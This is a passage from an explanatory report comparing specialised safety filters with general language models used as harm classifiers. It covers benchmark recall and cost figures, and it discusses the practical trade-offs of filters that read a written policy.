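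OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Accuracy on each individual policy may be much higher. If an answer counts as correct only when the verdict is right under every policy, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would score only about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

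### Specialised filters and general models

Any general language model can act as a filter with suitable instructions. To compare such models with specialised filters, Waibl and colleagues assembled 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some, took others from public datasets and generated the rest. They approved every prompt by hand, left out borderline cases and repeated the test five times.

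In an early run, one model relied partly on the wording of the synthetic prompts to detect harm. This small model from the French company Mistral caught 97% of the harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers paraphrased the synthetic prompts, its recall fell to 94%, while the other models' results hardly changed.

Each general model received the same short instruction, to answer 1 if the prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. The models received no policy, so the main results show how closely each model's default classification of harm matches the researchers' own. The table gives recall, with medians over the 15 specialised filters, which include Azure's, and the nine general models, which include GPT-5.2.

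| Kind of harm | Specialised filters | General models | GPT-5.2 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 83% | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 77% | 67% | 90% |
| Sexual content | 98% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Manipulation and fraud | 82% | 93% | 95% | 26% |
| Privacy | 86% | 84% | 93% | 13% |
| Cheating and spam | 72% | 74% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberattacks | 96% | 97% | 100% | 7% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 97% | 97% | 99% | 51% |
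| Physical harm | 96% | 96% | 96% | 74% |
| Other crimes | 95% | 94% | 98% | 29% |
| Harm to minors | 97% | 97% | 97% | 88% |
| *False positive rate* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Overall median recall was 89% for specialised filters and 90% for general models. The specialised filters did better on hate speech and self-harm, and the general models did better on manipulation. GPT-5.2 caught only 67% of the self-harm prompts but 95% of the harmful answers to such prompts. It may classify a message from a suicidal person as a call for help rather than a harmful request. An operator could reasonably choose either interpretation, but the instruction did not specify one.

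The best specialised filter, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false positives. The best general model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, not significantly fewer. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89%, also with no false positives. Because the test included only 300 harmless prompts, a filter with no false positives in it could still have a false positive rate of about 1%. None of these general models is newer than February 2026.

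Speed and cost differed more than accuracy:

| Filter | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.51 s | $0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.04 s | $0.49 |

These figures are for processing one prompt at a time. When Qwen3Guard processed many together, its cost fell to $0.004 per 1,000 prompts, less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's.

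In a separate run, Waibl and colleagues tested whether more detailed instructions would help. They tried a longer instruction that referred to general usage policies, with and without the list of 11 categories. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Short instruction | Longer instruction | Longer, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
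| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Three of the four models did worse with the list of categories than with the short instruction. But adding the list to the longer instruction helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt one, so the list did not always cause the drop. A list of categories is much less specific than a policy with exceptions and examples. Because the benchmark leaves out borderline cases, it contains few of the prompts where a detailed policy would matter most.

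### Rewriting a rule instead of relabelling

The main advantage of a policy-reading filter is that staff can change a rule by editing a document. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that staff can also try several versions of a rule before adopting one, and that communities with different standards can share a single model. This matters most to organisations that have few labelled examples and no staff to train a classifier.

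For larger companies, a filter that reads a written policy has less of an advantage over retraining than it used to. Sangfor can add a new harm to its guard within a day, and Anthropic can generate new training data from rewritten rules. A policy-reading filter is still more convenient if the rules change every week or differ between hundreds of customers.

A model that reads the policy has to process it again with every message, which adds computation. Roblox Guard took 870 milliseconds for a typical request with 770 tokens of input. A model that also writes out its reasoning can take longer, and OpenAI warns that computation and delay may make it impractical to run gpt-oss-safeguard on all traffic.

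A cascade can run the policy-reading model less often by sending it only suspicious messages. But if the first stage's training data reflects the old rules, it may let newly forbidden messages through without sending them to that model. The operator would have to retrain the first stage after all, or lower its threshold so that more messages get the second check.

Sensitivity to wording is another weakness, as the large effect of different instructions on Fomin's prompted Llama already suggested. A policy that is clear to a lawyer may work poorly as an instruction to a model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), published with ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open safety tools, explains how to write such policies and choose their length. The operator may need fewer machine-learning specialists, but it needs people who can write and test policies for a model.

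A policy also doesn't contain all the knowledge a filter needs to apply it. A rule against misleading investors won't help a model that hasn't learned what a "haircut" means in finance. In MOOD, a general model that scored conversations using only written principles also caught few of the unfamiliar failures.

### Gaps in the policy and cases to test it

Someone still has to write each harm into the policy. A general model with a short instruction may flag a harm that no policy mentions, because it also draws on a general notion of harm. Contradictory training discourages a filter from relying on that notion, so that it follows the written rules even when they are unusual. The better this training works, the more likely the filter is to let through a harm that the policy omits by mistake.

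To check whether the filter follows a new rule, the operator also needs labelled cases that the change affects. In the example of the 10,000 messages, the new policy changes the label of only 80, so a filter that still applied the old policy perfectly would be right 99.2% of the time.

Testing takes far fewer labels than training. If the filter catches about 90% of the newly forbidden messages, around 140 examples are enough to estimate its recall on them to within five percentage points. But only 60 of the 10,000 messages are newly forbidden, so annotators labelling a random sample would have to read about 23,000 messages to find 140. Staff could write the examples themselves in much less time, but these would mostly test the filter on violations they had already thought of.
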